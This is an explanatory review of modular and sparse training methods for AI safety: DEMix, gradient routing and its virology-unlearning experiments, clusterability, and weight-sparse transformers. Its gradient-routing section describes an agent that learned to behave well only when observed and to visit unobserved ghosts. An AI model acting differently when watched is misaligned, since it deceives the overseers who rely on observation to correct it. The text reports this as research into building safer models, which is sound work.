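DEMix's main advantage is that a developer can remove an expert. In the smallest model, removing the medical expert raised perplexity on medical text from 12.4 to 18.6. A model trained without any medical papers reached 21.9, so removing the expert raised loss about 70% as much as leaving the papers out of training. For news and general web text, removing the expert raised perplexity more than leaving the source out of training did.

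Removal is incomplete because the attention layers and token embeddings still learn from every source. Gururangan and colleagues say that switching off an expert does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the text. They measured removal only by perplexity and only at the smallest model size.

DEMix also works badly when some subjects have much less text than others. Its experts are all equally large, and Gururangan and colleagues assumed that each would have enough data. Their smallest source had 700 million words, but Roland and colleagues had only about 40 million tokens of virology. A DEMix-style virology expert would have to learn the basics of language from that small sample, because it cannot use what the general expert has learned. Roland and colleagues therefore left DEMix out of their main experiments, though they did test it on synthetic stories.

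One remedy is to have all subjects share some MLP layers, but when Gururangan and colleagues alternated shared and separate layers in preliminary experiments, performance fell sharply on the most distinctive sources. The two findings are compatible because separate layers can learn everything a subject needs from billions of tokens, but not from 40 million. Later work keeps a shared core and uses the labels to decide which parameters are trained on which text.

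DEMix experts don't depend on each other, so a developer can also train a new one later. In the largest model, adding eight experts for new sources lowered average perplexity on those sources from 17.0 to 12.5 without making the model worse on the old ones. FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, applies this idea to data that its owners won't share. Each owner trains an expert on their own data, and the developer then combines the experts into one model and can leave any of them out. This separates knowledge by owner, and it separates knowledge by subject only if each owner's data covers a different subject.

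### Experts the size of a neuron

Other researchers have tried to design experts that are easier to interpret than those in standard mixtures, by making them smaller or their activity sparser. Monet uses hundreds of thousands of very small experts per layer, in the hope that each will hold one narrow piece of knowledge. MoE-X uses wide experts in which few neurons fire, and it sends tokens to the experts with the sparsest activity.

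Schug went to the limit and made each expert a single neuron. The neuron has no activation function at all. If z is the token's vector, the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ · (w_inᵢ · z) · w_outᵢ, summed over the chosen neurons

Each neuron takes the dot product of z with its input vector, multiplies the result by its gate gᵢ, and adds that much of its output vector. The choice of neurons is the only nonlinear step, so once the gates are fixed, the layer is a single matrix that researchers can study with ordinary linear algebra.

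Scoring every neuron separately would take a lot of computation, so each neuron's score combines one score from each of two shorter lists. A group of 10,000 neurons needs two lists of 100, or 200 scores in total. The layer has 16 groups and uses 8 neurons from each. With 10,000 neurons per group, it would use 128 of its 160,000 neurons on any token, or 0.08%.

Schug compared this design with dense layers, a standard mixture of experts and PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts, using the same training compute for each and models of up to 4 billion parameters. The single-neuron linear experts were competitive at every budget, and Schug makes the stronger claim in the abstract that they improved perplexity. At the largest budget, the linear version, which has no activation function, reached a perplexity of 18.2, and adding any of three common activation functions raised it to between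 20.6 and 21.1.

This is close to what safety researchers hoped for, a more transparent layer that also improves prediction. But the largest compute budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, about enough to train a dense 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens. Qiu and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much compute to train their 15-billion-parameter mixture.

The evidence for readability comes from an even smaller model, with four layers, trained on simple children's stories. Schug compared the sets of neurons the model selected for different tokens and found that similar sets often went with similar meanings, but did not test whether individual neurons have single meanings. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, and the sets for characters' names resembled each other, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it. When Schug swapped in the gates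 from a different prompt, the model's answers to simple factual questions shifted moderately, which suggests that some of the knowledge is stored elsewhere. The gates come from a learned network that nobody has explained, so knowing exactly what the selected neurons do does not explain why the model selected them.

It is also unclear whether the gain at equal compute would hold on real hardware. Current chips are fastest when many tokens use the same block of weights, because they can load the block once and apply it to all the tokens. With single-neuron experts, each token needs its own scattered selection of weights. Schug warns that equal operation counts don't translate directly into equal training time, and the comparison did not give the designs equal training time.

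Larger experts use the hardware more efficiently. In DEMix, the processors assigned to one source share an expert and do not have to exchange its updates with other processors, so at the largest model size each processor did about 8% more operations per second than in the dense baseline. Ordinary mixtures also run efficiently as long as the load is balanced across experts, which is one reason developers balance it.

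## 2024: Gradient routing into chosen parts of a network

DEMix kept its experts separate, so none could use what the others had learned. In *Gradient Routing* (October 2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues at ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers, proposed separating only the learning. The whole network processes every text, but each text can change only chosen parts of it. The team argued that developers might not need to understand a whole model if they could control where it stores a few dangerous capabilities.

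### Masking the gradient

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Backpropagation computes the gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss. It multiplies the effects along each path from a unit to the loss, then adds up the results. An example can therefore change any weight that influenced the prediction for it.

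Gradient routing multiplies the gradient along each connection by a number α, called a mask, which depends on the data:

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) · (routed gradient at u) · ∂u/∂v, summed over the units u that v feeds into

With α = 1, training is ordinary. With α = 0, the example can't change anything through that connection, and a negative α pushes the weights in the direction that makes the network worse at the example. The masks apply only to the backward pass, so every part of the network still contributes to the prediction.

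Suppose a model has a general module with one weight, a, and a virology module with one weight, b. When a virology feature is present, the model predicts a + b, and the right answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, each training step raises an unmasked weight by half the remaining error.

| Stage | General module (a) | Virology module (b) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
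| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a batch labelled as virology | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After an unlabelled batch with the same feature | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

On the labelled batch, the error is 1 and the mask blocks updates to a, so only b rises. On the unlabelled batch, both weights can change, but the error is now 0.5, so each rises by only 0.25. The prediction is then exact, so more unlabelled batches would change nothing. Deleting the virology module leaves a prediction of 0.25. Without the mask, both weights would have reached 0.5 on the first batch, and deletion would have left a prediction of 0.5.

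The order of the batches matters in this example. After three labelled batches, the unlabelled one would raise weight a by only 0.06. If the unlabelled batch came first, both weights would reach 0.5 immediately, and the labelled batch would then change neither.

Masking adds very little computation. Cloud and colleagues applied masks to the outputs of a few layers, which takes far fewer operations than the matrix multiplications in those layers. The method is therefore less competitive mainly because it reduces the model's quality.

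### Splitting an image encoding

The simplest experiment used an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. The team routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the encoding and 5–9 to the other. They also added an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers, and a smaller penalty on correlations between the halves.

To test the split, the researchers trained a separate decoder on only the half of the encoding meant for digits 5–9, without letting this training change the encoding. If the split worked, the decoder should rebuild 5–9 well and 0–4 badly. The table gives its average error per pixel.

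| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with an L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Routing with both penalties split the digits almost perfectly, and the main decoder, which used all 32 numbers, still rebuilt every digit with low error. Routing alone did not produce the split. The penalties without routing raised the error from about 0.08 to 0.13.

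The last two rows show why the penalties were necessary. An autoencoder that had never seen the digits 0–4 could still encode them as well as the others, because handwritten digits share so many strokes. Leaving data out of training does not prevent an ability that the model can learn from the remaining data. With a strong L1 penalty, even an autoencoder trained without routing lost much of that ability.

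A similar experiment on a classifier for photographs of 100 kinds of object also separated the two halves, but accuracy fell significantly. Quick checks suggested that routing, not the L1 penalty, caused the drop. The good result on digits may therefore be due more to the ease of the task than to routing having little effect on accuracy.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues first add new neurons to some of the MLP layers. They then train the model from scratch and route the unwanted data to the new neurons, mostly by reducing the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. Finally, they ablate the new neurons and briefly train the model on wanted data to repair the damage.

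The method restricts only the updates from unwanted data. Wanted data updates both the new and the old neurons, so the rest of the model may come to depend on neurons that the developer plans to delete.

The team first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The unwanted data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about 20% of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers and set the mask according to how typical each word was of tree stories. They routed "tree" fully, "bird" partly, and "the" not at all.

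In most runs, the researchers labelled only some of the tree stories and treated the rest as data the model should learn. They compared the procedure with three others. Data filtering trained a new model without the labelled stories. RMU scrambled an already trained model's internal representations of tree stories. DEMix trained a model with one expert for tree stories and one for everything else, and the researchers then deleted the tree expert.

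Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on tree stories more than any other method, including data filtering, when labels were incomplete. Its loss was still the highest after the team retrained each model on 64 tree stories to see whether the knowledge would return. With complete labels, data filtering resisted retraining best. RMU raised the loss most at first, but retraining undid most of its effect. Gradient routing was about as resistant as RMU once the team allowed for its general loss of quality.

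The loss on the other stories rose in proportion to the amount of data routed, and one of the researchers later said in the forum discussion that performance had suffered a lot. In a story about a girl named Lily, for example, the model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

### Separating the costs of routing and deletion

This damage came from deleting neurons that routing had made important, not simply from having fewer neurons. The team gave a control model the same extra neurons, small L1 penalty, deletion and repair, but no routing, and deleting its extra neurons had a negligible effect. The L1 penalty had no measurable effect either, as the loss on tree stories was 1.47 with and without it.

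The virology experiment shows how large that harm can be. The team trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and some biology papers from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deletion, they trained the model on about 4 million tokens of general text, then on two of the biology papers to try to restore the knowledge.

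| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone raised the loss by 1.94 nats on general text and 1.69 nats on the biology papers, so it was not selective. After further training, the loss was 0.03 nats higher than before deletion on general text and 0.18 nats higher on biology. Biology remained worse even when the team left out the 20 routed tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

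A commenter objected that the comparison was uneven because the model had many different texts from which to recover its general ability, but only two papers from which to relearn biology. The researchers agreed and repeated the test, retraining on the original mixture of data. Performance on general text again recovered almost fully, while performance on biology stayed about 0.1 nats worse. The effect was smaller than in the first test by almost half.

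Closing the remaining gap of 0.03 nats on general text would take about 24% more compute under the Kaplan scaling law without a loss floor. This gap is only the increase in loss from deletion that remained after repair. Cloud and colleagues compared the repaired model with the same model before deletion and did not report the loss of an ordinary model trained on the same text, so routing could have made the model worse throughout pretraining without affecting any number in the table.

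When the team routed unwanted data to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, deletion hurt performance more on the data they wanted to keep.

### An agent that is only sometimes observed

The third set of experiments removed a behaviour instead of knowledge. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares containing a diamond it was supposed to reach and a ghost it was supposed to avoid. The researchers could tell which one it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could see whether each square was being observed, so it could learn to behave well only when it was observed.

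Ordinary training did produce that behaviour. When the researchers rewarded the agent for finishing and punished it for observed visits to the ghost, it learned to avoid observed ghosts and went to unobserved ones whenever they were closer. Training only on episodes with a known outcome also failed when observation was below 40%, however long it lasted.

For gradient routing, the team built an agent with two experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a gate that mixed their outputs. They rewarded the agent for reaching either square. When they could see which square it had reached, only that square's expert learned from the episode. Otherwise, both experts learned. After training, they set the gate to use only the diamond expert. With 5% of outcomes observed, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

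To estimate the penalty, the team compared the routed agent with one whose trainers could see every outcome but used only a matching fraction of the episodes. When the routed agent's trainers observed 10% of outcomes, it learned three to four times faster at first, but its best score was about 0.2 lower on a scale where reaching the diamond earns at most 1. The routed agent almost never sought out the ghost, but it would walk into one on the shortest path to the diamond.

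This approach also works only if the remaining expert behaves sensibly on its own, which Cloud and colleagues say does not hold in general. They distinguish a capability, such as finding a route to the ghost, from a disposition, such as choosing to take it. Dispositions may be easier to isolate, since a security researcher and a hacker share many skills but use them differently. But a developer who deletes a disposition can't freely repair the model with more training, because that training might bring the disposition back. The language models relied on this kind of repair.

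### Absorption

A developer who can label unwanted data can leave it out of training, so gradient routing has an advantage only if it also captures unwanted data that is unlabelled. Cloud and colleagues called this effect absorption and proposed an explanation for it. In their explanation, labelled data creates useful features in the chosen module, and those features then help the model predict related unlabelled data. This reduces the error on that data, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

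This happened in the two-module example, where half of the error was already gone before the unlabelled batch. It would not happen in DEMix, because DEMix switches off the virology expert when the model processes unlabelled text. The general expert would train on the full error of 1, reach 0.5 after one batch, and approach 1 after more.

The results on children's stories fit this account. Filtering left the unlabelled tree stories in the training data, so the model still learned about trees. DEMix did even worse. Unless every tree story had been labelled, deleting its tree expert lowered the loss on tree stories, because the remaining expert had been trained on more text, including the unlabelled tree stories.

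Another experiment suggests that absorption extends to related ideas. The team trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the team had not routed. Changing the coordinate's value while the model was running produced text about California in four out of five samples, although one of them called California wine the third largest industry in Florida. The paper doesn't compare the model's loss with an ordinary model's, so the penalty is unknown.

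Absorption remains a conjectured explanation for these results. The researchers worried that, in the language models, the new neurons might instead raise the probability of the routed words while the original neurons lower it, so that deleting the new neurons makes those words unlikely without removing any knowledge. Preliminary measurements on the children's stories counted against this explanation. The routed model was worse at predicting the unrouted words in tree stories than a model that had never seen such stories, but better at predicting the routed words.

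Absorption could also draw whatever general text shares with the labelled data into the module, so deleting the module could remove things the developer wants to keep. This might explain some of the damage to general performance, although Cloud and colleagues did not test it.

### Clusters without labels

Labels take work, so other researchers tried to make networks modular without them. The usual method is to add a term to the training loss that rewards a network for dividing into separate clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the inputs and outputs of a layer into groups and measure clusterability as

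C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss minus λC, where λ sets the strength of the reward. For a layer with two inputs, two outputs and weights of 3 within clusters and 1 between them, C is 18/20, or 0.9. At C = 1, the clusters in that layer no longer interact.

Ordinary networks are not modular in this sense. The best two-cluster division the team found in an image classifier had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Training for clusterability can make networks more modular with little loss of performance, at least in small models. A one-layer transformer trained this way became completely clusterable and still solved modular addition. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) had already reported making small networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

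It is less clear whether the clusters mean anything. In the February 2025 version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters in an image classifier specialised, and that one was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to have four clusters, and found that one or two were usually enough to predict a token correctly. This shows that the clusters can work independently, but not that each has its own subject. In a July 2025 revision, they concluded that clustered models had no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, though they did form smaller circuits, the parts of a network that a given task needs.

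This result is unsurprising because the loss function rewards weak connections between clusters but doesn't take subjects into account. Spreading virology knowledge across four clusters therefore scores as well as keeping it all in one. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, likewise found that modular structure does not generally produce specialised functions unless the separation is extreme. Gradient routing, by contrast, uses labels to control which module learns virology.

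### The objections in 2024

The researchers thought the penalty was the most likely reason gradient routing might fail. In their *Gradient Routing* forum post, they wrote that the structure they wanted might be unnatural for neural networks, so any method of imposing it would carry a penalty, or that routing might be a poor way to impose it. They also had to tune which tokens to route, how many neurons to use and how strongly to mask, and thought this tuning might be too expensive for larger models.

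One commenter doubted that developers of frontier models would accept any method that interfered with the whole of training. The commenter argued that researchers had tried modular training before and that it never caught on because a jointly trained model can share its parameters in the best way. DEMix gives this some support, since its separate experts did worse on sources that overlapped with others. The success of mixtures of experts shows that the objection doesn't apply to all modular models, but their routers can share an expert between subjects whenever that helps, while gradient routing deliberately restricts sharing.

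Another commenter was unsure whether gradient routing's compute penalty could ever be less than tenfold, but gave no calculation, and the paper's experiments did not measure the penalty. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested the original method and found that the model's final loss was about what a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training, which suggests a penalty of roughly fivefold. The commenter also thought that absorption was probably crucial for large training runs, where some unwanted data will always be mislabelled, and would not have been shocked if descendants of the method became essential to AI safety by 2030.

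Asked about performance, the researchers said they were already working on a less aggressive mask. The original mask blocks the gradient at a layer's activations, which also stops the unwanted data from training earlier layers through that path. Masking the gradients of individual parameters instead would let those earlier layers learn from it. One team member estimated a roughly 40% chance of finding a setup with much more stable separation and a smaller performance penalty, and saw no point in scaling up without one.

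They also tried to apply Expand, Route, Ablate to already trained models but could not get it to work. A developer would therefore have to decide to use the method before pretraining.

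## November 2025: Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

After gradient routing, which aimed to make parts of a model removable, a team at OpenAI returned in November 2025 to making parts readable, this time through weight sparsity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, describes small language models in which as few as 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Leo Gao led the project and had also led OpenAI's work on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4.

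In a dense model, each neuron already connects to thousands of others, so spreading a feature over many neurons takes no extra connections. When the number of nonzero weights is limited, spreading a feature uses up more of them. If 20 later neurons read a feature from one neuron, they use 20 weights, but if the feature is spread over ten neurons, they use 200. This pushes training toward keeping each feature in one place.

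The team also gave its models many more neurons than they would otherwise need, with only a few dozen connections each. Connections are scarce in these models, whereas in the four-token example from Bricken and colleagues, a neuron became polysemantic because there were too few neurons.

### Training with a shrinking number of weights

The models are close to GPT-2 in design. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After every training step, the team kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

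Suppose a matrix has four weights but can keep only two, and their values are (0.90, −0.04, 0, 0). An ordinary training step changes them to (0.91, −0.02, 0.03, 0.01). The first and third are now the largest, so the other two are set to zero, giving (0.91, 0, 0.03, 0). A new connection has replaced an old one, so training can keep searching for the most useful connections.

The team started each model dense and steadily lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models). It also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at many points in the network, but zeroing many more worsened the trade-off between performance and interpretability. It added one dense, easily interpreted table of which token usually follows which, so that the sparse weights did not have to memorise this.

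The training text was Python code written by two of OpenAI's base models. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. The vocabulary had only 2,048 tokens.

### Finding the smallest circuit

The team wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the choice is whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. Others test whether the model can tell if a list needs one closing bracket or two, or if a variable is a set or a string.

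For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or attention-head channels, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. The search can switch off any node by fixing it at its average activation over the training data, so that it carries no information about the task. An optimiser looks for the fewest active nodes that reach a target loss. The team repeated this search 256 times for each pair of model and task to find good settings.

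The team checked whether the circuit left at the end was sufficient, meaning it performs the task without the rest of the model, and necessary, meaning that removing it makes the full model fail.

### How the model closes a quotation

The clearest circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It completes a string that began with a single or double quotation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains the circuit's four steps.

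The token embeddings put single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another. In the first MLP layer, two neurons combine these channels, one to detect any quotation mark and the other to distinguish the two types. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and the second's to copy its type to the current token. The output matrix turns the copied value into a score for the matching closing quote.

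The following example uses made-up activations for the text `print('hello`. The attention head applies a softmax to the detector's values to decide how much to read from each token:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type | Share of attention | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| `('` | 4 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| `hel` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| `lo` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

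The total is −0.95, which raises the score of the single closing quote. If the string had begun with a double quote, the type would have been +1 and the total +0.95.

The head's query would normally let the current token influence where the head attends, but here it appears to be constant. Fixing it at one value raised the loss on ordinary training text by only 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. Even in ordinary code outside the task, the channel that receives the copied value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The team describes this node as cherry-picked and notes that many others are less clear.

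### Larger circuits and a predicted failure

The circuit for counting brackets is much larger. The researchers described its main part, which has 6 channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, but left out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. The main part measures nesting depth by averaging a signal over the whole context.

This suggested a way to make the model fail. If the signal is 1 on each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, its average over 20 tokens is 0.10 with two opening brackets and 0.05 with one. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens also give 0.05, so a long nested list looks like a short flat one. When the team made nested lists longer, the model began closing them with one bracket instead of two. A misleading code comment caused the opposite mistake on a flat list. Predicting new mistakes is better evidence for a description than fitting the examples used to write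 it. The attack also worked on dense models of similar ability.

The team found a two-step method that the model uses to track whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the variable appears again, a second head looks for that name and copies the type back. This circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. The researchers thought that both this circuit and the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

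In the harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they fired, so explaining when they fire would not fully explain them. One node in the bracket circuit had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two nested lists.

### The trade-off with capability

Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved the trade-off, so a larger model could predict better with circuits of the same size.

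Scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable remained difficult. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as dense models of comparable capability. Under the Kaplan scaling law, which has no loss floor, a sparse model trained with the same compute as a dense one would have a 26% to 41% higher loss.

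### Why skipping zeros is slow

A matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 weights has about 16.8 million entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 16,800 affect the result. A chip that multiplies the whole matrix uses 99.9% of its operations on zeros. Most of OpenAI's training multiplied whole matrices in this way.

Chips do this because they are fastest at dense multiplication. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second in its tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices, and about 60 trillion outside them. Tensor cores work on regular blocks that the chip loads from neighbouring memory locations. If the nonzero weights were spread evenly, a block of 128 by 256 entries would contain about 33 of them, so there would be almost no empty blocks to skip.

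The chip's slower general-purpose cores can skip individual zeros. Judging by peak speeds alone, this should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero, and about 60 times faster at 1 in 1,000. In practice, the team found it was faster only below 1%, presumably because collecting scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

The tensor cores on some Nvidia chips can run up to twice as fast if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, because they can skip the zeros. The team measured a smaller speedup in its tests, and even a twofold speedup would offset little of a hundredfold penalty.

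Even a chip built for sparse models would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to send each weight from an arbitrary place in memory to the right arithmetic unit. The wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units. The team therefore concluded that models with irregular zeros could never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones.

### What better engineering could recover

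Training adds inefficiencies that faster sparse multiplication would not remove. Each step involves three large multiplications for every weight matrix. One computes the layer's output, one passes the gradient back to earlier layers, and one computes the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse matrix. The third multiplies two mostly dense matrices, and it has to compute gradients for the zero weights too, because any of them might become large enough to keep. If all three take equal time, eliminating the time spent on the first two would make training only three times faster.

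The optimiser had the same problem. The team used a version of Adam, which stores two running averages for every weight, including those at zero. Discarding most of these averages saved memory but noticeably hurt training.

Moving gradually from dense to sparse weights reduces the saving further. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100% to nearly zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run, so even a chip that skipped every zero would save at most three quarters of the computation.

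Many neurons also died during training, meaning they stopped contributing but still used compute. To limit this, the researchers required each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, though they weren't sure they would do so again. Selecting the largest values at every step was slow until they replaced sorting with a faster search for the cutoff.

They thought most of these problems were tractable. Faster schedules for removing weights reached a similar final loss in some tests. A developer could choose which weights to keep only occasionally instead of at every training step, and could reset dead neurons to revive them. Serving a finished model requires no gradients, optimiser or gradual removal of weights, so efficient sparse code might help more there than in training. The researchers did not estimate how much each cause contributes to the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty, so it is unclear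 how far these improvements would reduce it. They had chosen to experiment quickly instead of rebuilding their software around sparse operations.

### Readable mid-sized models and bridges

In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, leogao (2025) wrote that developers are unlikely ever to train frontier models this way. The team's main goal was to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size. If researchers could understand even a model at the level of GPT-3, they might learn which mechanisms to look for in more capable dense models.

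That would still be a large step, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, thousands of times as many as the sparse models have nonzero weights. The plan also relies on sparse and dense models solving problems in similar ways. As preliminary evidence, the team found that the same tokens were hard to predict for both, with about as much overlap as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But the same token can be hard for two models for different reasons.

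In a comment on leogao's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to much larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals and principles. The team acknowledges in its paper that explanations of complex behaviour would be enormous even under optimistic assumptions, so other AI systems might have to help interpret them. It also accepts that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

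The second plan is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with bridges, which convert the dense model's activations at each layer into the sparse model's activations and back. Training rewarded both accurate conversion and good predictions when the computation started in one model and finished in the other, so the converted activations had to be usable by the other model.

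To test the bridges, the team identified one channel in a four-layer sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse channel would change if the quotes were single, and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to output a single closing quote. A similar edit to a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

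Like a sparse autoencoder, a bridge leaves the dense model as competitive as before, but it still requires training a sparse model. The team suggested reducing the compute needed for training by covering only a narrow and important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Its two experiments used small models and simple code, so they provide little evidence about whether that would work.

### Whether the small circuits are real

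A circuit can be small, readable and accurate without being what the full model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

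The researcher then used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task took more, but the search shouldn't be able to find such a small circuit for something the model never learned to do.

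Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model also answered about 81% of same-gender prompts correctly, so it could not have been relying on the second method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that failed on nearly all the same-gender prompts.

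Normalisation contributed to the problem, as it had with softmax linear units. Pruning makes the final activations smaller, and the last normalisation scales them back up, so a few weak nodes can have a large effect. When the researcher fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy.

These tests set removed nodes to zero, while OpenAI's replaced them with their average activations. The researcher thought averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for the pronoun task would have had around 100 nodes. OpenAI's team also wrote that its circuits would not fully pass stricter tests, such as replacing removed nodes with values from random text. The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training, but the sixteenfold figure depends on pruning both kinds of model and might change with a more faithful method.

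### Interpreting individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero weights from MLP layers, rather than circuits, to find out when each one matters over the whole range of training text.

The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short programs, each describing those places, for example "the current token is a three-digit number beginning with 2". To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied, and then only where it did not.

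Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. Restoring the weight only on tokens where its description applies reduces the rise to 0.0002, recovering 80% of the effect. Restoring it only on the other tokens reduces the rise to 0.0009, recovering 10%. This weight would count as interpretable because the first recovery is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, since one that applied to every token would recover the whole effect without explaining what the weight does.

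| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. OpenAI's model may have had an advantage because Python is easier to describe with short rules than general text is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML version of the study, reports the figures for new text, 17–35% against 5–9%. The stricter test in the last column lowers all of the percentages but makes the gap between sparse and dense models proportionally larger.

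Sparse training therefore seems to make weights more readable even without pruning. However, at least 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass the strictest test, although about a quarter of those with a large effect on the loss did. Even a description that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

*Beyond Masked Sparsity* (2026) presents a layer that stores only the nonzero weights and computes gradients in sparse form, which addresses two of the inefficiencies OpenAI described. It reports savings in time, memory and energy when nearly all weights are zero and batches are small. Large training runs usually use big batches, for which dense hardware is most efficient.

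*BARTER* (2026) instead removes weights in regular groups, leaving a smaller dense matrix that ordinary software can multiply quickly. This is faster on both GPUs and smartphones, but the resulting model is unlikely to be as readable, because OpenAI's method depends on each neuron having only a few connections, and the units left in a dense matrix are still connected to one another.

Other researchers start from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones:

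W ≈ A · B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. A unit that reads three inputs and writes to four outputs needs seven weights but affects twelve entries of W, so two sparse matrices can approximate a much denser one.

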